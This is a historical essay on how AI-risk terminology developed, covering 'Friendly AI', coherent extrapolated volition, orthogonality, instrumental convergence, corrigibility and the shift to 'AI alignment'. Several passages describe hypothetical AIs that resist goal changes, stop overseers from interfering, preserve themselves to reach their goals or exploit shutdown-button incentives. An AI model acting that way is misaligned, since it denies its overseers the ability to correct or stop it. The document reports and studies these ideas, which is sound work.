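*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) included a glossary of more than 150 entries over some 46 pages, which wiki editors could have consulted when they argued about the term "Friendly AI" in 2009. Its odd mix of entries includes "giga", "e.g.", the chess champion Garry Kasparov and "external reference semantics". In one entry, Yudkowsky apologises for referring to AIs as "ve".

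Yudkowsky was still changing his terms on 10 June 2001, five days before the book's launch, when he renamed "Friendly goal systems" to "Friendship structure". The book had been half of a longer document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he split in two that May. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) had already referred readers to a text of that title, so the term "transhuman AI" predates the book.

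### Friendly AI in 2001

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits humans and doesn't harm them, once it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He chose "Friendly" to cover any behaviour that a person would call friendly, without committing anyone to a particular design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship.

The glossary gives "Friendly AI" three senses: a field of study, an AI designed to be Friendly, and an AI that is currently Friendly. An AI designed to be Friendly that later stopped being so would fit the second sense but not the third. The glossary applies "unFriendly" to an AI that exterminates humanity, but also to any AI "not designed using Friendly AI design principles". A harmless AI built on other principles would therefore be unFriendly, which is hard to reconcile with the wish for a word that favoured no design.

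Yudkowsky knew that people would disagree about which behaviour was friendly: "Ask twenty different futurists, get twenty different answers". He thought some of the disagreement would disappear if the right behaviour depended on the AI's job and on the facts. He imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there.

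This works when people share an aim and disagree about how to achieve it, but it doesn't help much when their aims differ. Yudkowsky admitted that he still had not defined Friendly behaviour, though he summarised it for human readers as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He also wanted an ideal Friendly AI to act rightly even if all its programmers had got the definition wrong.

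*What is Friendly AI?*, the institute's short introduction for outsiders, appeared on Kurzweil's website in May 2001. It defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". This simple definition outlasted the glossary's more complicated one. The wiki had a similar definition in 2009, and Burden and colleagues gave nearly the same wording in 2023.

### A plan with a name for every step

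Many of the other terms name steps in a plan. Programmers would first build a self-improving seed AI, which in a hard takeoff could go from human-level intelligence or below to superintelligence within days or hours. "Controlled ascent" was a rule that the AI should not improve itself faster than the programmers could guide it. For a very young AI, the safeguard might be a simple program that saved the AI's state and stopped it if progress suddenly sped up.

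In a "wisdom tournament", the AI would work out what it would have done if it had been slower, biased or misinformed about ethics. If it would still have acted well, it had a good margin of safety. An AI that became superintelligent could serve as a "Transition Guide", developing nanotechnology or whatever else it needed to lead humanity through the Singularity.

One possible result was the "Sysop Scenario", in which a superintelligence acts as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. Yudkowsky called it a "living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People could ask the Sysop for almost anything except someone else's death or more than their own share of the solar system.

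The two most technical terms concern goals that people can correct. *What is Friendly AI?* explains the problem through an AI in a car factory whose ultimate goal, or supergoal, is to paint cars green. The managers decide they want red cars. The AI predicts that if it accepts the new goal, it will paint fewer cars green. That is a bad result by its current goal, so it resists the change. It would also resist programmers who tried to make its goals more flexible.

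Yudkowsky's remedy was external reference semantics, in which the AI would treat its goal as a guess about something outside itself, namely what its programmers had in mind. Their instructions would be evidence about the real goal, and a correction would be useful new evidence.

Causal validity semantics adds an understanding of where the goal came from. Suppose a programmer tells the AI that the sky is blue, and the next day adds that it is purple at night. The AI should realise that it believed the first statement only because the programmer said so, and that the correction should therefore override it. Likewise, if the programmers made a mistake when they gave the AI a goal, it should not defend the result.

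This leaves the AI to work out what the programmers meant, which they may not fully know themselves. Yudkowsky also used the term "anchor" for cases in which a programmer thinks something is a good idea but can't say why. The AI would then have to look for the reason by studying the programmer. He called one of his accounts of this process "only a rough explanation".

### Existential risk and the paperclips

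Bostrom defined "existential risk" by sorting dangers on a grid. One side shows whether a danger affects one person, a local group or all of humanity. The other shows whether the harm is endurable, meaning the victims could recover or cope, or terminal, meaning it would kill or permanently cripple them. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom called risks that are both global and terminal existential.

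Nick Bostrom wanted a separate term, "existential risk", because the usual ways of handling danger fail for such risks. People learned to deal with fires, epidemics and dangerous animals by trial and error over many disasters, but nobody would survive human extinction to learn from it.

Bostrom changed the definition as he revised the paper. When he announced a draft to the Extropians in May 2001, the abstract included threats that "could ruin the potential of human civilization for all time to come". In a notice on the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* page, he wrote of "humankind" going extinct or losing its potential. The published definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life". The difference matters for AI because if machines killed everybody and then built a flourishing civilisation, humankind would be extinct but Earth-originating intelligent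 life would not.

The published paper divides existential risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", partly after a poem by T. S. Eliot. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", a society of people greatly enhanced by technology. A peaceful, comfortable world in which no one could ever be enhanced this way would therefore count as an existential disaster. Transhumanists would readily accept this, but many people who use the term "existential risk" today probably would not, and may not know that the original paper included it.

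The paper also treated AI as only one of many dangers. Bostrom tried to list the bangs in order of probability, and "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a simulation that gets shut down.

The entry on superintelligence borrows from a draft by Yudkowsky, which Bostrom cited. Bostrom warned that programmers might "mistakenly elevate a subgoal to the status of a supergoal". In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing that person in the process.

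Yudkowsky's glossary also had a name for this, the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", after an unsolved problem about prime numbers. He recalled hearing that version in conversation with Minsky, whose very similar warning he had dismissed as elementary in 2000. The example later passed from the glossary to a journal article, but without the name.

A year later, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* used paperclips instead. In the version that Burden and colleagues describe, a superintelligence has the task of making as many paperclips as possible. It concludes that it should turn the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory and stop its overseers from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. The wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the goal is deliberately dull, because readers have strong feelings about curing cancer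 or winning wars but hardly any about paperclips.

The change also made the point clearer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both described the mathematical case as a mix-up between a subgoal and a supergoal, as if the machine had malfunctioned. The paperclip machine does what its goal requires, so the problem is the goal itself.

The example was popular enough to acquire several meanings. Burden and colleagues use it to explain both perverse instantiation and instrumental convergence, while the wiki connects it to the orthogonality thesis. These are three different claims, and someone can accept one without accepting the others.

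### Coherent extrapolated volition

In May 2004, Yudkowsky tried again in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to say what a Friendly AI should do. He joked that the text should not become "dreadfully obsolete" until late June, then added that it had taken two days (Yudkowsky, 2004).

In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky used the word "volition" to distinguish what people want from what they ask for. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. His decision is A, but his volition is B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. An AI that followed only decisions would give Fred box A, like a genie that grants wishes to the letter.

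To extrapolate a person's volition, the AI predicts what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wished to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred says this is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. A wiser Fred would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

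The AI would do this for all of humanity and act where the results agree, which is what "coherent" refers to. It would consider how strong and settled preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something should also require less agreement than bringing something about.

Three more terms describe how far the AI can trust an extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. If the result is too chaotic, a young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely.

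Yudkowsky acknowledged leaving parts vague, calling the main definition "poetic", the three measures "ad hoc" and the extrapolation itself "something complicated". Burden and colleagues ask how much agreement would be enough, but his text doesn't give a figure. They add that he intended a design philosophy, not a blueprint.

In 2001 the Singularity Institute thought that making an AI Friendly would take little effort compared with making an AI at all. By 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky had come to think that wiping out the human species would be easier than making an AI Friendly. The hard part, in his view, was giving a self-modifying AI a goal that would not lead it to kill everybody. An AI that learned to make people smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

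Yudkowsky changed what he meant by "Friendly" within three years. In 2001 a Friendly AI was one that did what people would call friendly, but by 2004 it was one that carried out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. These definitions could easily conflict, because he allowed that people today might not understand their own extrapolated volition. Readers could not tell from the capitalised word alone which meaning a writer intended.

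He was not happy with "AI" either. In a "misleading terminology alert" he wrote that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

### Where "artificial general intelligence" came from

"Artificial general intelligence", one of the field's most successful terms, came from outside the field, and at least two people thought of it. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security for systems that could rival the human brain and do almost any industrial or military work that needs human intelligence. Bostrom, who was part of the field's early community, cited the paper in 2002 for its argument about arms races but did not take up the term, and it did not spread from there.

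The term "artificial general intelligence" spread from a book title. In about 2002, Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin were collecting chapters on AI with broad, human-like abilities. They wanted a title that distinguished it from the narrow systems most researchers were building, but "Real AI" seemed likely to annoy those researchers. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" instead. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter in 2002, but the book did not come out until 2007, the year SIAI put the term in its mission statement.

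The main ambiguity in the term "artificial general intelligence" is how general an AI must be. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* requires an AI to be skilled at intellectual tasks across at least the range a human can manage. It also treats the term as a synonym for some meanings of "human-level AI", a term it calls more ambiguous.

### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom named two claims that many arguments about AI had taken for granted. The first was the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The word "orthogonal" was already familiar in these circles, and Yudkowsky had defined it in 2001 to mean that two variables can change independently.

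Bostrom's argument that a machine's intelligence and goals can vary independently depends on his use of "intelligence" to mean "something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general". A machine with this skill might list the actions open to it, predict the result of each, score the results, and take the action with the highest score. Because the scoring rule is a separate part, the machine's designers could replace a rule that counts paperclips with one that counts cured patients and leave the rest alone. They could also make the machine much better at prediction and planning without changing the rule. Greater intelligence would then make the machine better at achieving its existing goal without making that goal more benign.

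The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind can't have a goal it is unable to represent, and a superintelligence that wanted to be stupid would not stay superintelligent for long.

People who believe in objective moral truths might object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover those truths and act on them. Yudkowsky told the Extropians something similar in September 2000. By June 2001 his glossary described objective morality as "Probably nonexistent", but he still listed its discovery among the events that might cause an AI to break with its programmers.

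Bostrom applies the orthogonality thesis only to planning and prediction, not to everything that people might call reason or wisdom. A truly wise mind might have to be morally good, but a machine could lack that kind of wisdom and still plan extremely well, which would be enough to make it dangerous.

The answer works, but it makes the orthogonality thesis rather modest. The thesis is only that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal. Writers who go straight from this to a forecast of disaster have left out how likely it is that anyone will build such a machine.

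### Instrumental convergence

The second claim is that agents with very different final goals would use many of the same means to reach them. Burden and colleagues trace it to the paper on "drives" that Omohundro presented at the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008. He expected goal-seeking systems to preserve themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves, behave rationally and resist changes to their goals.

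Suppose a machine makes 1,000 paperclips a day and its goal is to make as many as possible. If its owners switch it off tomorrow, it will make 1,000 more, but if it runs for ten years, it will make about 3.65 million. It therefore has a reason to keep running, even though it doesn't fear death and nobody gave it self-preservation as a goal. The same is true if its goal is to make stamps or cure patients. Extra money, materials and computing power would also help with any of these goals.

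A mind judges a proposed new goal by its present one, so it will usually reject the change. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he knows he would then kill people and he doesn't want that. The AI that insists on green cars reasons the same way.

Bostrom's new name was an improvement because "drive" sounds like an urge, such as hunger, while "instrumental" shows that these goals are means to something else. *Creating Friendly AI* already had a section called "Convergent Subgoals", so the idea had three names in eleven years.

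Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, gave the main objection in a 2020 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, which Burden and colleagues cite. Most possible goals might well lead a capable agent to seize resources, but engineers don't choose goals at random. Most bridges stand up, even though most ways of putting their parts together would produce rubble. Engineers also develop an AI's abilities and goals together, so they may notice and correct bad behaviour while the system is still weak.

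Omohundro had partly allowed for this, since he expected the drives to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Defenders of the argument reply that counteracting them is very hard. "Corrigibility" (Soares and colleagues, 2015) considers a machine with an off button and asks how much it should value being switched off. A machine that values it too little will resist, and one that values it too much will behave badly enough that its overseers have to press the button. If the designers make the machine indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the result is less than excellent.

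This is a good reply for a machine that maximises a utility function, but it doesn't settle whether advanced AI must be such a machine. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, don't obviously behave that way. Garfinkel's objection therefore weakens the argument as a forecast, since the argument alone isn't enough to predict what engineers will build, but the objection doesn't show that the engineers will succeed.

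### How *Superintelligence* renamed older ideas

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas together in one book for readers who had never seen the mailing lists. Burden and colleagues say it received a fair amount of media coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. They think the publicity may have helped bring in the researchers and money that followed.

Several terms in Bostrom's book are new names for things in Yudkowsky's glossary. Yudkowsky's "Devil's Contract Problem" describes an AI that follows the letter of an order but not its spirit, either out of malice (the "diabolic" variant) or because it doesn't understand (the "golemic" variant). He complained that people raised this problem "far too often given its relative severity and probability". Bostrom called much the same thing perverse instantiation and made it one of the book's central problems. For example,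 an AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces in a smile, which closely resembles Yudkowsky's smiley-face example from 2004.

Bostrom also showed why such an order would be hard to correct. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop could never be completely sure that it had counted correctly, so it would keep checking and might turn the whole planet into equipment for counting them.

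Bostrom replaced "hard takeoff" with "fast takeoff", which takes minutes to days. He added a moderate takeoff of months or years and a slow one of decades or centuries. With these ranges, people who disagreed about speed could say by how much.

The closest term to "Sysop" is "singleton", meaning an agent with no opponents. Bostrom was using it by 2002, when he gave a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence as examples and cited Yudkowsky for the second. "Singleton" is the newer term. It covers more cases and does not rely on the idea of an operating system for the solar system.

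Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that there was probably no such thing as a "superintelligent AI", because a real superintelligence would be as different from an AI as people are from amoebas. He distinguished a weak form of superintelligence, human thought at enormous speed, from a strong form that differs from us as we differ from chimpanzees. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes much the same two forms as "speed superintelligence" and "quality superintelligence". It adds "collective superintelligence", a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system.

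Bostrom sorted possible AIs into four types: oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out one command at a time; sovereigns, which act on their own; and tools. A new reader can roughly guess what these words mean, which hardly anyone could do with the older term "causal validity semantics". People could also use Bostrom's terms without accepting anybody's design, because they mostly name problems or types of machine, while the older terms tended to name parts of Yudkowsky's solution.

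Of the 71 entries in the AI Impacts glossary, 31 cite a page of *Superintelligence*, and several others, such as "decisive strategic advantage", come from the book without a citation. This is better evidence for Bostrom's influence on the vocabulary than for a consensus among forum members. The forums and lists still mattered, because he took some of his material from people who wrote there.

### What became of ten terms from 2001

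The table compares ten terms from *Creating Friendly AI* with the AI Impacts glossary, which cites a 2015 work and so dates from 2015 or later.

| Term | Meaning in 2001 | AI Impacts glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | AI that benefits humans and doesn't harm them | No entry; "value loading problem" covers part of it |
| Seed AI | AI designed to understand and improve itself | Same name |
| Hard takeoff | Jump to superintelligence within days or hours | "Fast takeoff", under "takeoff" |
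| Transhuman AI | AI well beyond human intelligence | No entry; nearest is "superintelligence" |
| Sysop Scenario | Superintelligence runs the solar system and enforces its rules | No entry; nearest is "singleton" |
| Transition Guide | Friendly AI that leads humanity through the Singularity | No entry |
| Wisdom tournament | AI tests itself by imagining that it is slower, biased or misinformed | No entry |
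| Controlled ascent | Self-improvement must not outrun the programmers' guidance | No entry |
| Causal validity semantics | AI treats its goals as the product of fallible people | No entry; nearest is "value learning" |
| External reference semantics | AI treats its goals as guesses about something outside itself | No entry; nearest is "value learning" |

Of the ten terms, only "seed AI" has an entry in the glossary under its old name. "Hard takeoff" appears in an altered form. The other eight are missing, including "Friendly AI", which "AI alignment" later replaced, but for five of them the glossary has a related idea under another name.

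This is a hand-picked sample, and it leans towards terms for Yudkowsky's own designs. "Superintelligence" is in both glossaries, so replacing "Transition Guide" with it would have doubled the number of sampled terms that appear in both. A missing entry also doesn't prove that a term had fallen out of use. Bostrom explains external reference semantics and causal validity semantics in *Superintelligence* and credits them to Yudkowsky. Both terms reached a large audience, but the glossary's compilers still left them out.

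Yudkowsky's own readers also dropped some of the terms. Read the Sequences' *Glossary*, which volunteers compiled to explain the vocabulary of his later book of blog posts, has no entry for hard takeoff, controlled ascent or either kind of "semantics". It also has no entry for Friendly AI, although it uses the term when describing MIRI's work. The volunteers may have thought that readers already knew it.

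Yudkowsky says on his website that everything he wrote "dated 2002 or earlier" is "completely obsolete". Burden and colleagues report that he said this about most of his work from before 2002, which puts the cut-off slightly too early. Both cut-offs include all of *Creating Friendly AI* and its glossary. On the same page he complains that "Singularity" has acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" since the institute's founding, and tells readers to forget the word.

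Some terms probably fell out of use more because the plans behind them were abandoned than because the community decided to drop them. The term "wisdom tournament" is needed only by someone who plans to build an AI that holds them, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had planned to build one, had disowned that plan by the time *Superintelligence* came out.

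## How "AI alignment" replaced "Friendly AI"

"Friendly AI" lasted longer than most of Yudkowsky's early terms. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) still used it in the title of *Why We Need Friendly AI*, a March article for the philosophy journal *Think*. By the end of that year MIRI was calling its goal "aligned" AI. The change is fairly easy to follow because MIRI kept dated drafts and several people have described it, though their accounts don't all agree.

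### What was wrong with "Friendly"

Muehlhauser (2014), in *Some alternatives to “Friendly AI”*, worried that the term made MIRI sound as if it were building C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*. It also seemed "a bit whimsical for a serious research program". One reader replied that people took it to mean an AI that is your friend, or one that obeys orders. A commenter on the linguistics blog Language Log (2025) remembered the same confusion. The capital F was supposed to prevent it, but is inaudible in speech.

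A commenter named Toby, who talked to parts of the British government about the risks of advanced AI, called the term an albatross. Toby could never use it in those meetings without undermining the argument.

The term was also associated with one author and one institute. *Robot Ethics*, by Blake, Stahl and Fairweather, treated "Friendly AI" as the Singularity Institute's own proposal, and its subtitle said that "Friendly AI" wouldn't work. The paper found the analysis in *Creating Friendly AI* insufficient and offered another way to make artificial agents behave ethically. But it mistook the name of a goal for the name of a method, because the institute's simple definition of a Friendly AI was an AI that benefits humanity, and the paper's alternative would also produce one if it worked.

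The longest reply to Muehlhauser's post defended the old term. Yudkowsky evidently wrote it, since Muehlhauser answered it as coming from the person who had picked "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky wrote that the term was there "to just not sound like anything", and that any replacement should perhaps come from Greek or Latin. He disliked "safe AI" much more. Most of MIRI's supporters were enthusiastic about technology, and to them "safety" was the word that opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified food used to demand unlimited spending on tiny risks. The word also suggested that engineers could attach a safety module to an otherwise normal AI.

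Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky was worrying about the wrong audience, because MIRI most needed brilliant researchers and a "whimsical home-brewed term" put them off. He pointed out that nobody objects to the name "computer security", although no computer is perfectly secure. He preferred "AGI safety", which he called his least-disliked option, and did not consider "alignment".

### The rival names

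Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued for "safety engineering". In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, he argued that it was a mistake to let machines make ethical decisions or to give them rights. He challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe, even while improving themselves. Yampolskiy and Fox, who worked with the Singularity Institute, made a similar case in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, but still asked for systems with "human-friendly values". Muehlhauser interviewed Yampolskiy for MIRI about the idea, and in August 2014 MIRI published its own introduction to the groundwork for AI safety engineering (MIRI 2014).

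The word "engineering" risked putting off the mathematicians MIRI was recruiting. While the research agenda was still in preparation, MIRI asked LessWrong readers to help name a new forum in the post *A forum for researchers to publicly discuss safety issues in advanced AI*. A postdoctoral researcher in differential geometry replied that "engineering" in the title would turn them away. MIRI had already ruled out "friendly", partly because people might think its staff hated AI or imagined it as a kind of person, but the post still described the forum's subject as technical problems in Friendly AI.

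Bostrom used "the control problem" in *Superintelligence*. Muehlhauser thought "AGI control" would sound more believable than "safe AGI", because most people can imagine containing a machine. But he expected the term to remind some people of slavery and lead them to ask whether sentient robots had rights.

Muehlhauser was harsher about "beneficial AGI", which he thought suggested a group of cranks writing at length, without any mathematics, about how AI must be "nice". In January 2015 some of the world's best-known AI researchers signed an open letter calling for "beneficial" AI, and it didn't make them look like cranks. Muehlhauser may have been judging how the word would sound coming from MIRI.

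### Dating the change

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, recalls that Stuart Russell suggested "alignment" to the institute in 2014, before anyone publicly used it as a name for the field. Russell was a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Bensinger also found that drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and used "aligned AI" by 20 November, though phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" had appeared earlier.

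MIRI's public documents fit these dates. On 18 October, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a "new problem area in Friendly AI research" and credited the work to the institute's "Friendly AI research team" and a colleague at FHI. On 23 December, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced the finished agenda, whose title began with "Aligning". That agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

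A copy of the first version of the agenda survives, though for a while people thought it had disappeared from the internet. It cites 2015 papers by Soares, so it may differ slightly from what MIRI posted in December 2014, unless he was citing work in preparation. MIRI's *Revisions* gives the dates of three versions, the last renamed in July 2016. That last version is a poor guide to the 2014 wording. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* has a section called "Value Specification" where the earlier text has "The Value Learning Problem".

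Russell himself began using the word in November 2014, in a debate on the website Edge about "the myth of AI". He warned that the goals people give a machine might not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". He argued that the field should therefore aim for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", and would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems.

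So Russell used the word in public about a month before MIRI did. But his Edge comment appeared in the same month that MIRI changed its wording, and the known dates don't show which came first. MIRI may have taken "alignment" from a conversation, as Bensinger remembers, or from the comment, according to another researcher's later reconstruction.

When asked about this at a public event, Russell said he had not coined the name. That is compatible with Bensinger's account, since Russell could have recommended a phrase he had come across elsewhere. Before "alignment" became the name of the problem, Shapiro and Shachter had published a paper on "value alignment" at a major AI conference in 2002, and some of MIRI's earlier papers had mentioned in passing that an AI should be aligned with human values.

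According to a longer account from MIRI's side, written after a short talk with Yudkowsky, both Russell and MIRI wanted to replace "Friendly AI" and disliked Bostrom's term "control problem". Nate Soares, the agenda's first author, skimmed this account and said it didn't quite match his memory. Russell's dislike of Bostrom's term is also doubtful, because in January 2015 he was urging an audience to start early on "the problem of control", and he later put that phrase in the subtitle of a book.

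### Why MIRI dropped "value"

According to Bensinger, MIRI dropped "value" from Russell's "value alignment" because the phrase might lead people to think that teaching an AI human values was the whole problem. He also found the phrase confusing because it could suggest that humans and machines each have values and need to reach a compromise, whereas Yudkowsky had generally used "values" to mean what humanity truly wants.

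The agenda supports the first reason. Only one of its six research topics is about learning values, and a machine with a perfect description of human values could still fail on the other five. Four of those concern how to design an agent that reliably pursues any goal, for example how it should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. The fifth is how to build an agent that tolerates its programmers' mistakes.

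*AI alignment*, an entry that MIRI's circle wrote for the reference site Arbital, compares alignment to pointing a rocket in the right direction once engineers have built it. The entry rejects "control" because the word suggests that the rocket is already pointing the wrong way and somebody must wrestle with it. It also rejects "AI safety" because the term suggests a separate speciality, whereas engineers have no theory of "bridge safety" apart from the theory of building bridges that stay up.

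MIRI's circle was slower to drop "value" than Bensinger's explanation suggests. An earlier version of the entry called the whole field "value alignment theory", and the current one still links to a "List of Value Alignment Topics".

### Corrigibility

The new problem area MIRI announced in October 2014 was "corrigibility", a name with a much clearer origin. Yudkowsky had asked on Facebook for help naming the concept, and in May 2014 Robert Miles proposed "corrigible reasoning", from the dictionary meaning of "corrigible", capable of being corrected or reformed. Years later a forum user who was "94% confident" of this story went looking for the thread, and it was found. Someone also remembers Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a name for the whole field, but nobody seems to have produced that thread.

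An AI is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would normally have reasons to resist being shut down or having its preferences changed. In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues (2015) studied this by considering a machine with a shutdown button. The machine should shut down safely when someone presses the button, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. It should also pass this behaviour on to any new systems it builds and to later versions of itself.

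The designers could make the machine indifferent between finishing its task and being shut down, which is called "utility indifference". This encourages reckless gambles and gives the machine no reason to put a working shutdown button in the next machine it builds. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all the requirements, leaving the problem "wide-open".

One of the agenda's three main challenges was how to ensure that an agent would help its programmers improve it, given that the first version was bound to contain mistakes. "Value alignment" would have been an awkward heading for this challenge, because corrigibility is useful precisely when a machine's values are wrong.

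### From the agenda to the open letter

Other institutes publicised Russell's Edge comment before MIRI's agenda came out. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), posted on 8 December, introduced him as a Berkeley professor and textbook author. FHI reprinted his passage on value alignment and said that it described FHI's own position. On LessWrong, one reader found it striking that such a respectable researcher was now saying something close to MIRI's view. Another thought "goal alignment" would be good branding, since a company with self-modifying share-trading software would want proof that the software's goal was still to make the company money.

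The conference in Puerto Rico ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Hibbard, who had argued on the old lists and blogs, attended alongside the heads of industrial laboratories. The organisers barred journalists and required the speaker's permission to share a talk, so the published slides are the best evidence of the wording used there.

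In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell used "value misalignment" to describe a machine that is extremely good at achieving something other than what people really want. Under "value alignment" he listed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and works out what goal would explain it. He later gave an example in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), in which a domestic robot sees its owner get out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine, add hot water and milk, and then look happy. The robot should conclude that people value coffee in the morning.

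This connected the new word to a technique that other computer scientists already knew. Russell also made the commercial argument that nobody would buy domestic robots after one had cooked the family cat because the fridge was empty. "Friendly AI", as the LessWrong wiki defined it by 2014, applied only to superintelligences, so it was irrelevant to robot manufacturers.

But the conference did not settle on Russell's word. His slides also proposed "provably beneficial AI", and the programme listed a session the next day, with Yudkowsky on the panel, on whether "friendly AI" was possible.

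Russell drafted the open letter that followed and was its first signatory. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatories on 11 January, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and DeepMind's founders. The total was nearly 7,000 when *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter* (2015), and the Future of Life Institute later put it above 8,000. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for a share of Elon Musk's funding for research on keeping AI beneficial.

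The letter that all these people signed used the phrase "robust and beneficial", which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) repeated in the title of the accompanying article on research priorities. The letter did a great deal for the subject and for the standing of the people working on it, but it mainly promoted a rival term to "alignment".

MIRI kept using its own term, "alignment". Taylor and colleagues (2016) put it in the title of a second agenda for the institute, this time about machine learning. MIRI renamed the 2014 agenda to distinguish the two.

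### A better word or better-placed speakers?

"Alignment" may have replaced "Friendly" because it was less misleading, or because a Berkeley professor was using it. Both reasons probably mattered, and some earlier cases help show how much.

Shapiro and Shachter used "alignment" at a respectable conference in 2002, without Russell's involvement, but some two decades later their paper had only 18 citations. A good term was evidently not enough. There is weaker evidence that Russell's attention was not enough either. The 2009 edition of his textbook discussed friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky, which put the term in front of a vast number of students, but it did not become the field's name. However, Russell was reporting someone else's term, and fewer people were worried about AI then.

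Russell's standing also can't explain the exact words that people adopted. The usual name today is MIRI's "AI alignment", whereas Russell said "value alignment" and later preferred "provably beneficial AI" and "the problem of control". Not everyone who heard "alignment" from both Russell and MIRI adopted it at once. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was in Puerto Rico with Russell and the MIRI staff, but in 2016 he still called his subject "AI control". He renamed his blog *AI Alignment* within the next two years.

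The most likely explanation is that Russell made it respectable to discuss the problem under a new name, while MIRI and its readers determined which name lasted. One could test this by examining early papers. If authors who cited neither Russell nor MIRI took up "alignment" quickly, the word itself was probably attractive. If nearly all the early users had cited or worked with one or the other, connections mattered more. An experimenter could also show researchers the same abstract with either "Friendly AI" or "AI alignment", and vary the author's affiliation separately, to measure how each affects their respect for the work. Researchers today already know which term won, however, which could bias the results.

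### Those who prefer "friendliness"

Some people still think the field chose the wrong word. One LessWrong commenter, who admitted that the opinion was unpopular, argued that an ant doesn't care how well a vastly superior mind is aligned with its goals, as long as that mind is friendly to ants. The commenter saw friendliness as an active choice to be benevolent, and "aligned" and "safe" as describing a passive state.

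The commenter's defence of "friendly" has some merit. The word at least implies goodwill towards whoever is affected, whereas "aligned" leaves open whose goals the machine should share, which later caused plenty of argument. But the commenter is defending the everyday meaning of "friendly". Yudkowsky used it as a technical term for any design that reliably behaved well, including a machine with no feelings towards anybody. MIRI had looked for another name because readers mistakenly pictured a kindly disposition.

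## How "AI safety" and "alignment" came to mean several things

MIRI replaced "Friendly AI" with "alignment", a more neutral term that was easier for others to adopt. Over the next decade, researchers with no connection to MIRI or LessWrong began using both "alignment" and "AI safety", and the meanings of both shifted. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) recalls someone in the field telling him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

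### Safety as the prevention of accidents

Before 2015, Yampolskiy had argued for "safety engineering" and Muehlhauser for "AGI safety", both with very powerful machines in mind. Krueger dates the wider adoption of "AI safety" to about 2015. He sees this as an attempt to make work on extinction risk respectable by grouping it with ordinary problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

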